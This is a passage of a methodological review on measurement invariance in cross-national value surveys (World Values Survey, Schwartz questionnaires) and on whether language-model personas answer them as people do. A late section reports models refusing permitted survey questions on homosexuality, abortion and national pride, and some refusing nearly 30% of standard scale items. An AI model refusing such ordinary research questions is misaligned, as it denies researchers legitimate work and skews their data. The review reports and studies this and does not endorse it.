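Rudnev adds that predicting something is not the same as measuring it. The number of internet connections per person would also correlate with wealth and democracy, but it is not a value. He especially warns against keeping a measure because it correlates with GDP per head and then using it to study what makes countries rich. Welzel answers that measures are equivalent whenever they produce the same outcomes, so for him there is no further question about what the score measures. His position resembles the view that personas need only predict answers, except that he wants to predict facts about societies.

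The two sides interpret the same pattern differently. Welzel and Inglehart report that the four components are more closely related in countries with more education and technology, and infer that modernisation gives people a coherent outlook. Sokolov thinks the pattern may only show that surveys are more reliable in such countries, in which case the low scores of poorer countries are uncertain. Even in the most developed countries, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely items are related, does not exceed 0.65, below the 0.70 that researchers usually require. If Welzel and Inglehart reply that a formative index does not need a high alpha, it is hard to see why a rising alpha should count in its favour.

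Some methodologists have since turned to the sources of bias. In a 2026 editorial, *Advancing Comparative Research*, Leitgöb and colleagues sketch a quality framework for survey comparisons that combines test theory with causal graphs, research on cross-cultural bias and the study of errors at each stage of a survey. Fischer and colleagues had called for something similar. Such an approach would be slower than running one test or computing one correlation, but it is better suited to distinguishing translation errors from differences in values.

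On the evidence so far, the WVS probably measures large differences between countries correctly. Sokolov's corrections modestly weakened the correlations for "choice", and he says he does not mean to overturn Inglehart and Welzel's main findings. Small differences between countries from different parts of the world are much less certain, and for most of the scales nobody has been able to estimate the size of the bias.

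### What this means for a persona on the map

If the critics are right, a persona that matches Jordan's point on the map would still correctly predict Jordan's score, but a researcher could not use the map to check whether it differs from a persona of Sweden by the right amount. Distances in different regions would also have no common unit, so the average distance that Tao and colleagues computed over 107 countries would have no clear meaning. Moving a persona by a few tenths of a point could be an improvement in one region and trivial in another.

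Researchers could use only the Western countries where Alemán and Woods found the scales comparable, but models' answers already resemble those countries' answers without a persona prompt. They could also compare personas on "choice" alone where the survey asked all three of its questions, but some models refuse to answer these questions.

If Welzel and his co-authors are right, countries' positions on the map are meaningful because they track facts such as democracy and development. That does not make a persona's position meaningful. A persona has no economy or parliament, so the corresponding test would be whether its position predicts what the model writes or advises. Compositional substitutability leads to the same test. On Welzel's criterion, a persona that reached Jordan's position through errors that cancel out would be acceptable only if it also had the same consequences.

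The formative defence also fits the map less well than the emancipative values index. The index is a plain average of items that Welzel chose on theoretical grounds, whereas the map's weights come from the correlations between answers. If those correlations vary from country to country, as Welzel accepts, the weights depend on which countries are in the data, and so does every persona's position on the map.

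Averaging also removes less error from a persona's answers than from people's. Averaging the answers of a thousand Jordanians removes most of their individual mistakes, while averaging a thousand replies from one model removes the randomness in its word choice but not any bias common to all the replies.

The argument about closed scales, on the other hand, implies that failing an invariance test is not enough to show that personas' answers reflect something different from what real respondents' do. Simulated respondents often give nearly identical answers, and such answers correlate weakly for the same arithmetical reason as those of a nearly unanimous country. Simulated Jordanians may therefore fail the test against real ones because they vary too little.

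## Are Schwartz value scales comparable across countries?

Schwartz's questionnaires do better than the WVS value scales in tests of equivalence. They often pass the test for equal loadings, so researchers can compare how values relate to other variables across countries. But when researchers test many countries together, the intercepts differ, which rules out comparing averages across the whole set. The version of the questionnaire and the choice of countries determine how many comparisons of averages are valid.

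### Seven values instead of ten

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, tested the 21-item version on the 39,596 people in 20 countries who answered it in the first European Social Survey, in 2002 and 2003. They first fitted a model with Schwartz's ten values to each country separately. Every question had a loading of at least 0.4 on its own value, but in every country at least two pairs of values were so closely related that the model could not separate them. Merging such pairs left between five and eight distinct values per country. For all 20 countries together, they used seven values, merging power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence.

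These mergers are consistent with Schwartz's theory. Of the 61 pairs of values that the researchers merged in individual countries, 59 were neighbours on the circle, and Schwartz considers the borders between neighbours arbitrary. Another method, multidimensional scaling, places questions on a plane according to how strongly their answers correlate. It separated all ten values in 15 of the 20 countries. *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale* (Knoppen and Saris, 2009) questions whether merging makes sense and proposes an alternative. Still, a persona study that reports ten separate scores from the 21-item version makes finer distinctions than the factor analysis supports.

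Davidov and his colleagues had to let four questions load on a second value to make even the seven values fit. The model then had a CFI of 0.91, which didn't change when they constrained the loadings to be equal across countries but fell to 0.82 when they also constrained the intercepts. Researchers can therefore compare how strongly valuing security is associated with opposing immigration in Hungary and in Ireland, but they cannot rank all 20 countries by how much their people value security.

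Comparisons of fewer countries can still work. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues reached an acceptable fit by letting the intercepts of five questions differ. Spaniards then scored 0.91 points higher on security and 0.42 higher on power and achievement, on a scale from 1 to 6, while Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism. Partial invariance requires at least two equal intercepts per value. All five questions belonged to merged values, which have four or five questions each, so enough equal intercepts remained. The other four values have only two questions each, so both intercepts had to be equal.

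Denmark and Belgium were also comparable on all seven values, but Belgium and Spain were comparable on only five. Two countries that are each comparable with Denmark may not be comparable with each other, because the questions that work differently vary from pair to pair, so a study of three countries has to test all three together.

Under partial invariance, researchers also have to estimate the averages within the factor model, which gives each deviant question its own intercept in each country. A plain average of the answers still includes the deviant questions at full weight. An alignment score that compares plain averages is therefore no more valid when two countries have passed a partial test.

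### More questions for each value

If two questions per value are too few to tolerate a faulty one, a longer questionnaire should do better. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) tested this with 602 students in Germany and 602 in Poland. The students answered the 40-item version, and the researchers then repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions that matched or most resembled those in the short version.

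In the 40-question version, the averages of all ten values except stimulation were comparable between the two countries. Conformity and tradition again had to be merged, so there were eight separate comparable scores. In the 21-question version, the averages for benevolence and hedonism were not comparable either. This version has two questions on benevolence, and the one about loyalty worked differently in the two countries, which left a single question to compare.

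The longer version also had faulty questions, but it had enough questions to do without them. For conformity, tradition and security, forcing all the intercepts to be equal cut the CFI from 0.914 to 0.760. Letting four intercepts differ raised it to 0.906 and still left seven questions that worked alike in both countries. The researchers had already dropped six of the 40 questions, however, and a result for students in two neighbouring countries is weak evidence about more distant ones.

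Some questions meant to measure the same value had more in common than that value could explain. Two universalism questions were about nature, two security questions were about the security of society, and two tradition questions seemed to measure humility. In the refined theory, nature, the security of society and humility are separate values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues found support for 19 distinct values among 6,059 people in 10 countries.

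The 57-item questionnaire written for this theory addresses several weaknesses of the older ones. It has three questions per value, so if one fails, the other two are enough for partial invariance. Each portrait is one sentence instead of two, because a respondent might resemble the person in the first sentence but not in the second. Every question is about what is important to the person described, whereas some of the older ones were about desires or feelings.

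### Exact and approximate tests in eight countries

The eight-country totals, 10 values in exact tests and all 19 in approximate ones, came from an experimental form of this questionnaire. Only five values passed the exact test of equal intercepts at least partially in all eight countries: the two forms of self-direction (in thought and in action), stimulation, societal security, and caring for people close to oneself. The other five of the ten failed in at least one country. Seven values failed in every country, including tradition, humility, achievement and both forms of conformity (to rules and to other people's feelings). Several of these would probably be of most interest in a persona study that contrasts traditional with secular countries.

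The approximate tests also left the researchers some discretion. Cieciuch and colleagues first allowed deviations with a variance of 0.01, then raised the limit to 0.02 for stimulation, achievement and humility when those three failed. They accepted tradition although its posterior predictive p-value was 0.028, below the usual 0.05. They had also left out nine questions that had performed poorly in an earlier study. They considered it too early to switch from exact to approximate tests, because nobody knew how much deviation was safe.

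The deviations that the approximate test tolerates may also add up rather than cancel out, for example if one translation makes all three tradition questions slightly stronger.

### The 57-item version in 49 cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is by far the broadest test. It covers 53,472 people from all inhabited continents and 32 language versions of the questionnaire. The samples came from many researchers' own projects, and most were not representative. The average age was 19.0 in Costa Rica and 45.6 in South Africa.

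Fifteen of the 19 values had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.60, a lenient threshold, in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction in thought passed that threshold in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only 4. The 19 values combine into four broad ones: self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change, and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). All four had an alpha above 0.70 in every group.

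The researchers then tested equivalence separately for the narrow values within each broad one. The table gives the CFI at each level.

| Values within | Same structure | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

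Each test gives one result for all 49 groups together, not a share of groups that pass. Equal loadings held for the first three sets of values, although the drop in fit of 0.011 for openness to change slightly exceeds Chen's limit of 0.01. Self-enhancement failed even the first level because its RMSEA was 0.088. Adding two correlations between similarly worded questions fixed this, and equal loadings then came close to passing. Equal intercepts failed for all four sets, with drops of 0.07 to 0.12, which exceed all common limits. Closed answer scales, which Welzel blames for much non-invariance, probably don't explain these failures, because they should have disturbed the loadings too.

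The percentages Schwartz and Cieciuch do report concern how well each model fits within single groups. The self-transcendence model met the RMSEA standard in all 49 groups, conservation in 96%, openness to change in 88% and self-enhancement in only 45%. Self-enhancement fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel, and the fit was generally poorer in less developed countries. They suggest that people who live with scarcity distinguish less sharply between kinds of self-interest. If so, a high score for power in Ghana may partly reflect what a Swede would call achievement.

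Schwartz and Cieciuch did not test for partial invariance of the intercepts. They expect some values to pass such a test in smaller sets of countries, and advise researchers to test the countries they want to compare. They also argue that equal loadings are enough to compare value hierarchies, meaning the order of importance of the values within each group. This is doubtful for values with similar scores. For example, a translation that words the tradition questions more strongly could move tradition down the order. The order is safer when the gap is large. Relative to people's average answer, the median group scored caring for close others at +0.79 and power over people at −1.40, and no plausible translation error would reverse that. Achievement scored +0.08 and face (protecting one's public image) +0.05, so their order could easily change.

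With all the groups pooled, the 19 values appeared around the circle in exactly the order that Schwartz predicted. Within single groups, one of the circle's two dimensions matched the overall pattern in all 49 groups, and the other matched it in 40. The clearest mismatches were in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

### A more favourable review

Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*. After reviewing 233 publications, they recommend the 21-item version for measuring values across cultures and report partial scalar invariance for self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation. They rate the 40-item version lower because it reached only partial metric invariance across 14 countries.

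Sheppard and colleagues' result for the 21-item version comes from a single study, Heim, Scholten and colleagues (2017), *Students' Value Orientations in Contemporary China*, which compared students in China, Germany and Russia. This result is compatible with the failure across 20 European countries, because the study covers three countries instead of 20, students instead of whole populations, and broad values instead of seven narrower ones. A broad value also has more questions, so it is more likely to have at least two that work the same way across countries. Similarly, the 40-item version did well with two countries and badly with 14, so the number of countries may have mattered more than the number of questions. The review does not cover the 57-item version. Despite their recommendation, Sheppard and colleagues warn against comparing average levels between cultures on nearly all the instruments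 they examined.

They also cite a finding that, across 19 countries, a person's country accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers to the 21-item version. The standard deviation of the country averages is then √0.04 = 0.2 of the standard deviation among all respondents. A translation error that shifts a country's score by that amount would be as large as a typical country's distance from the overall average. Sheppard and colleagues take the 4% as a sign that values are similar across cultures. It also leaves little room for error in a persona study meant to show that a model distinguishes countries.

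### Correcting for each respondent's average

Schwartz argues that response styles distort the scores, because his theory is about priorities: how important a value is to someone compared with that person's other values. As Cieciuch and Davidov explain, he recommends centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average over all the questions from each of their answers:

centred score = score for the value − respondent's average over all questions

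Centring can change which persona looks best. Suppose a questionnaire has only three values, with one question each, and a group of people and two personas give these answers:

| | Benevolence | Tradition | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Emphatic persona | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Flat persona | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On the raw answers, the emphatic persona is off by 1 on every value and the flat persona by an average of 0.67, so a researcher would choose the flat persona even though it has no priorities. After centring, the emphatic persona matches the people exactly, with scores of +1, 0 and −1, while the flat persona scores 0 on every value and is still off by an average of 0.67.

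Centring does not correct for unequal intercepts. Suppose a translation raises the answers to one of the two tradition questions in the 21-item version by half a point. The tradition score rises by 0.25 points, but the respondent's overall average rises by only 0.5/21, or about 0.02, so centring leaves an error of about 0.23 points. Centring does remove the effect of a habit of giving high answers throughout, which an invariance test can miss. A researcher who compares priorities therefore needs both centring and an invariance test.

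Centring also has drawbacks. It removes any real difference between people who care strongly about many things and people who care about few. It also makes scores depend on each other, since a higher score on one value lowers the rest. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore used centred answers to map the circle and report typical scores, but raw answers in their factor analyses. Their scoring instructions specify which statistical procedures should use centred scores.

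Readers of a persona study should check whether the researchers centred the scores of both the people and the model. If they centred only one side, the other side's overall average would appear as an error on every value. Centring may matter even more for models than for people, because a bias towards one end of the scale explained most of the differences between models on personality tests. Schwartz's portraits all describe people who care about something, so there are no oppositely worded questions that researchers could use to estimate this bias.

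### Comparisons a persona study could defend

Comparisons of correlations have the best support. With the 57-item version, researchers could test whether simulated Ghanaians who value tradition more are also more religious, whether this correlation is as strong as it is among real Ghanaians, and whether it differs from the correlation in Sweden as much as it does among real people. This requires equal loadings across groups, which held for tradition when all 49 groups were tested together. It also requires simulated people who differ from one another, so a prompt that names only the country is not enough.

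Comparing averages is defensible for a few sets of countries that have passed a test of equivalence. A study could compare Danish and Spanish personas on seven values with the 21-item version, or German and Polish student personas on eight scores with the 40-item version. The study would have to estimate the averages within the factor model. For any other set of countries, the researchers would need to run the test themselves on the human data, which are public for the European Social Survey.

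Comparisons over time within one country are easier to defend, since the translation stays the same. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, found equal loadings and intercepts between the survey's first two rounds in each of 19 countries. A researcher could therefore check whether the answers of a model's Polish personas change between survey years as real Poles' answers did, although there is little change to detect between rounds only two years apart.

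The study should also state whether it is about individuals' values or a country's cultural values, which Schwartz defines as expectations about how people and institutions should act. Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) point out that the 21 questions can measure either. A prompt for "an average Spaniard" could also elicit either.

All these tests cover only people, so the researchers would still have to test the personas as further groups.

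A comparison of Jordan with Sweden on tradition has much less support. Neither Jordan nor Egypt was among the 49 groups or the 20 countries. The only two groups that answered the 57-item version in Arabic were 420 Arabs in Israel and 240 people in Oman. The model for conservation, which includes tradition, did not meet the CFI standard in either group.

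## Do prompted personas answer value questionnaires the way people do?

A questionnaire can work the same way in Denmark and Spain but differently on a model that plays Danes and Spaniards. Researchers test for this by checking whether personas' answers to different questions correlate as people's do, and whether the answers stay the same when the format changes. Personas' answers usually correlate more strongly than people's, even with models released in 2026. Changing the format also often changes the answers, but most of that evidence comes from older models.

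### Opinions that fit together too well

Americans who favour gun control are more likely to support abortion rights, but many people hold only one of these views. Political scientists call the strength of such links constraint. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured it in 28 language models, using demographic personas and 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey.

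One measure of constraint is the share of the variation in all the answers that a single dimension captures. If every pair of the 52 answers had a correlation of 0.1, this share would be (1 + 51 × 0.1)/52, or about 12%. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be 31%. The personas had substantially higher constraint than real respondents, both on this measure and on one that uses all the correlations. Their answers followed the main dimension too closely and lacked the secondary patterns found in people's answers.

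Much of the excess seems to come from the traits in the prompt. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for these traits, constraint fell far more for the personas than for people. For example, suppose party is the only link between two opinions and correlates with each at 0.4. The two opinions will then correlate with each other at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a model exaggerates party's correlation with each opinion to 0.8, the two opinions will correlate at 0.64, four times as strongly.

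*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found this pattern in three American surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among personas as among people. Two random halves of the human sample differed by at most 8%. The personas answered like "a population of ideologues", whereas research since the 1960s has found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that consistent ideologies are concentrated among the politically engaged.

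Adding randomness to personas' answers weakens the correlations between opinions, but it also makes each persona's answers change from one day to the next. If only half the variation in each answer is stable, a correlation of 0.6 between two opinions will appear as 0.3. With the open model Qwen, personas varied through a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse or invented life stories were only 33–59% as consistent as people over ten days. When the researchers made the same personas consistent, the excess correlations returned.

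The study's own method gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities and some stable disagreements with its party. With Qwen, these personas were 95% as consistent as people, and their answers on unrelated issues were correlated roughly as much as people's are. But the overall error in the correlations was still 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two human samples. The method also needs published breakdowns of real answers by party, and it only partly improved the results with GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model in the study.

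### Questionnaires with a known structure

Psychological questionnaires are a stricter test than opinion surveys, which cover many loosely related topics, because a questionnaire's authors know which questions should belong together. *Plausible but Not Valid* used 68 questions about work engagement, performance and attitudes to change, which 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in 2020. Each of 37 models received profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing 11 details such as age, role and sector, and answered in their place.

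The researchers combined five comparisons with the human data into a score from 0 to 1. The comparisons covered the spread of answers, their correlations, the reliability of the scales, one chain of relationships between them, and differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89 against the full sample, so a perfect simulation would have reached about that level. A Gaussian copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.82. This statistical method uses no language model and copies each question's distribution of answers and the correlations between questions.

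The models got some group differences about right. Changing a persona's role, for example from employee to manager, moved its answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real people in these roles. But the simulated answers would have misled anyone using them to study how attitudes are related. On four of seven paths where people showed no indirect effect of one attitude on another, the simulated data showed a significant one. On the work-engagement scale, the factors in 10 models' answers resembled the human factors no more than they would have if the questions had been shuffled.

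In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up on the same employees, the average correlation between two questions was 0.36 in the typical language model's data, compared with 0.22 among all 263 people and 0.25 among the 100 whose profiles the models received. Cronbach's alpha was also higher for the models' subscales, at 0.88 compared with 0.81 for people's. A high alpha normally suggests a good scale, but here it results partly from simulated employees answering too consistently. The samples were small, and people were answering about their jobs during the first months of the pandemic, so the exact numbers may not carry over to value questionnaires.

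Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, came closest to a formal test of equivalence between people and models. A digital twin is a persona built from one person's earlier answers and characteristics. Zhang and Ma gave four models varying amounts of this information and had them complete a personality questionnaire. They then linked questions whose answers varied together and checked whether the questions formed the same clusters for twins and people, and whether each question was tied to its cluster equally strongly. The first check corresponds to configural invariance and the second to metric invariance.

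One model, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the five expected clusters however much information it received, while the others often put some questions in the wrong cluster. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. Loadings differed significantly for more than half the questions and were often stronger for the twins, so even twins that portray everyone's trait correctly will exaggerate how differently people answer. The twins predicted people's answers better when given richer information, especially if it was relevant to personality, and worse when given only demographic traits. A prompt that names only a country gives a model even less information.

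*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls this kind of test "trivial and irrelevant" for judging a model's ability, because human data often fail it too. Zhang and Ma's second sample gives the objection some support, since even people's own answers did not divide neatly into five traits, and twins of those people could hardly be expected to do so. But the strongest findings against personas come from comparing simulated answers with human answers, rather than with a fixed standard that people might also fail. Personas do clearly worse than both a second sample of people and the real answers of the people simulated.

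### The missing test across countries

The studies so far compare people with models, mostly within one country. Someone who uses personas to compare Jordan with Sweden needs a test with at least four groups: real Jordanians, real Swedes, and personas of each. No published test of a value questionnaire seems to cover all four groups and check both loadings and intercepts.

If a questionnaire works differently for Jordanians and Swedes, accurate personas should reproduce the difference. If the simulated groups were equivalent but the real ones were not, the model would probably be using one pattern of answers for everybody and moving it up or down. Passing an invariance test among personas alone is therefore weak evidence that they answer as people do. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) found that simulated men and women shared the same factor structure and had practically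 equal loadings, with a CFI of 0.954 before the loadings were constrained and 0.953 after. The CFI fell to 0.932 with equal intercepts. These results show that a model can produce tidy data for two groups, but they don't show that either group resembles people.

The closest thing to a cross-country test measures personality rather than values. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, GPT-4 answered a ten-question inventory as Americans and South Koreans, in English and Korean. It reproduced the differences between the two countries on all five traits, but its answers were higher on average, varied less and had lower structural validity than people's. The inventory has only two questions per trait, so it is a weak test of structure.

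Two studies examine the structure of answers to the World Values Survey. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) prompted the small model phi-3 to answer 193 questions as each of ten groups, including Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They compared this method with additional training on Reddit posts from each group. The additional training brought the distributions of answers closer to the survey, while persona prompts matched the correlations between questions slightly better. Neither method came close to the human correlations.

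Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from the groups' average answers, so the correlations describe how values vary together across groups, not within a person. With only ten groups, two unrelated questions will often have a correlation of 0.3 or more by chance. The groups also overlap. A German woman, for example, can belong to three or four of them.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, correlated individual respondents' answers instead and measured how far apart these correlations were across six countries and four small models. Distances between countries ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). In one set-up, Mistral's average answers were about as close to the American averages as another Western country's were, but its correlations were 1.62 away. Llama 3's averages were further from the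 American ones, but its correlations were closer, at 1.29. Part of these distances may be noise, because each model's correlations come from far fewer runs than the thousand or more people surveyed in each country. The models also had no national personas, so the results show that accurate averages can hide wrong correlations, but not how often a prompt naming Iran would produce them.

Evidence from newer models is more favourable, though it concerns attitudes to AI rather than values. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answer a 2024 Eurobarometer survey in the roles of real respondents from across the European Union. Some models reproduced meaningful differences between countries and much of the ranking of which personal characteristics best predict the answers.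 They did worse on questions about specific uses of AI at work, and a model that ranked groups correctly could still get their levels wrong. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues recommend judging simulated data by their intended use, which is sensible, but comparing values between countries would still require an equivalence test.

The European Union is also an easier test than the world as a whole. *Beyond WEIRD* compared GPT-4's personas with real participants from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The personas' average answers were reasonably similar to the participants' in all three countries, but the correlations between simulated and human answers over the full set of questions tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states.

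### Is a correct Schwartz circle good evidence?

Even if simulated people's answers form the circle of values that Schwartz's theory predicts, the model may not have learned how human values work.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They used five prompts, with 300 runs each at two temperatures. One prompt contained only the instructions. Three others added a name, a short invented biography, or an age, gender, occupation and hobby. The fifth, called a value anchor, told the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. They took the anchors' wording from a different questionnaire about the same 19 values.

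To compare the results with people's, they mapped the 19 values in two dimensions according to their correlations, rotated the map to fit the one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances between each value's two positions. A total of zero would mean a perfect match.

| Prompt | Distance from the human circle |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.42–0.92 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
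| Invented biography | 0.22–0.58 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

With instructions only, a model's answers hardly differed between runs, so there was little variation to correlate. GPT-4 also ranked obedience to rules first and caring for close others 18th, while people rank them 16th and first. The demographic prompt most resembles a typical persona prompt, and its results ranged from nearly as good as those of the anchor prompts to very poor. Only the anchor prompts produced a recognisable circle of values with every model.

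The anchors' success has a simple explanation. Rozen and colleagues found that an anchored value receives the highest score, and that the other scores fall in a smooth wave with distance from it on the circle. For a value at angle θ and an anchor at angle φ, such a wave is

score = a + b cos(θ − φ)

where *a* is the average score and *b* is the height of the wave. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is then cos(θ₁ − θ₂). It is about 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of a circle apart, and −1 for opposites, which is a perfect circle. But the researchers supplied the variety themselves by choosing anchors from all around it. The model only had to give similar scores to similar values.

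It could do that from the wording of the questions. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used only the text of the 57 questions, without personas or answers. They put each question through models that produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The questions all sound alike because each says that something is important to someone, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding from each one. The adjusted embeddings showed which questions resembled each other and which were opposed.

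The similarities between values calculated this way explained 55% of the variation in those from human data (a correlation of about 0.74). The resulting map also resembled the map from people in 49 countries. A persona could therefore produce much of the circle just by treating questions with similar meanings alike, without representing how any group of people thinks.

People may do something similar when they fill in the questionnaire, and the wording would then explain part of the human circle too. That would weaken the circle as evidence about people without strengthening it as evidence about personas. The circle is also weak evidence in a comparison of cultures because nearly all cultures share it. A model could reproduce it while giving simulated Jordanians and simulated Swedes exactly the same values.

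Departures from the circle, such as Ghana's, would be more informative. The wording of the questions predicts much the same circle everywhere, so if Ghanaian personas departed from it in the same way real Ghanaians do, that would show the model had learned something specific to Ghana. Rozen and colleagues' prompts named no countries, so their results can't be used to test this.

### Changing the format

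A persona's answers should also not depend on details of format that have nothing to do with values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on a four-point question.

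This is a serious problem for comparing a model's answers with people's, because the format could determine which country the model appears to resemble. It is less serious for comparing two personas in the same format. If reversing the options raises the answers of simulated Jordanians and simulated Swedes equally, the difference between them does not change. Khan and colleagues' experiment does not show whether the shifts are equal across personas, because it tested the models' own answers rather than those of national personas.

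The researchers also tested values indirectly, through hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote technology-sector cover letters in pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then evaluated the applicants. The researchers varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, whether they gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether they answered as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. Of the 24 comparisons (four changes on six dimensions), 13 showed an effect with a *p* value below 0.01. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, which was on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation.

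No people took the hiring test, so it is unclear how much more the models' answers change than human recruiters' would. People also judge options differently when they see them side by side, and an applicant and a manager may reasonably prefer different letters. The test does show that one format is not enough to establish a model's cultural preferences.

An earlier study concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. In a further experiment, Khan and colleagues got a similar result when the model had to favour one of two countries, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it for every pair.

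In a test of steering with national personas, a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues produced model answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt improved automatically using example answers reduced this ratio to 1.94, so another country's average answers would still have been a better guide than the persona.

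The 6.14 is suspiciously high because it is worse than chance. A model that picked among four options at random would miss a country's average by about 0.4 of the scale, or roughly two to four times the typical difference between countries. The models may have confused the two ends of the scale, and examples could have corrected that. A similar mistake might explain a result in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), where personas put European countries in roughly the right order on trust in the police but in nearly the reverse order on attitudes to homosexuality.

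Nguyen and Ahmad used prompts that described a generic human being in ten wordings and in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They found more noise than signal for 49 of 117 model-question pairs. Tone affected some models much more than others. It moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

These figures compare noise with the spread between models, not between cultures. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.6 points across seeds and wordings, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is 1.2, so the question fails. But if countries' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise is small compared with the differences between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also add the two sources of noise. If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, their sum gives a ratio of 1.2, whereas the usual formula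 for independent errors, √(0.6² + 0.6²), gives 0.85. The count of 49 failures therefore probably errs on the high side. The failures show that these models are hard to tell apart on the map, but not that a Jordanian persona would be indistinguishable from a Swedish one.

A low ratio does not make a position correct, either. Qwen2.5-3B was among the steadiest models, but it scored so high on the secular-rational axis that it fell outside the part of the map the researchers displayed.

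### Questions that models refuse

Some models refuse to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every wording. AceGPT-7B refused the question on national pride, and with some tones it refused other questions too. Contreras cites earlier research in which major models refused nearly 30% of the questions on standard human scales.

Nguyen and Ahmad point out that models refuse some questions more than others. The training that makes models cautious about sensitive topics affects the questions that best distinguish cultures, so the remaining answers can mislead because they come from less divisive questions. An analyst may even mistake refusals for reliability by recording them as answers that never varied.

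Filling in missing answers requires a guess. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral answer for AceGPT-7B on the national pride question, the model's results were close to those of countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, even though it was built for Arabic. They offer this only as an illustration. Libovický instead reworded some questions to avoid refusals, replacing "your life" with "human life", but someone may value human life in general and still be unhappy with their own.

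Refusals depend on the topic and the prompt as well as on the model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 99.2% of the completed requests produced a full set of valid answers, but the prompts gave the models detailed personas and asked about work, which few developers would treat as a sensitive subject. People also decline to answer, and survey organisations leave out some questions in some countries, such as those about homosexuality in Egypt. A Jordanian's refusal may reflect local norms, but a model playing a Jordanian refuses because of its developer's policy and would probably also refuse when playing a Swede.

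### Do newer models do better?

Khan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Rozen and colleagues tested older ones. Nine of Nguyen and Ahmad's 12 models have at most 8 billion parameters. Their newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more noise than signal on only one of the ten questions. However, its answer on homosexuality differed from its answer to the first wording in 25 of 29 rewordings. These answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were probably small. Larger models are not necessarily more stable, since GPT-4o had more noise than signal on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

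Newer models seem fairly consistent when the prompt stays the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave 31 of its models the same questionnaires 20 times. The typical model's scale scores had a reliability of 0.87, and 23 of the 31 models reached at least the published human figure of 0.78. This does not rule out the format effects that Khan and colleagues found, because a model can give the same answers to the same prompt every time and still answer differently when the options appear in reverse order.

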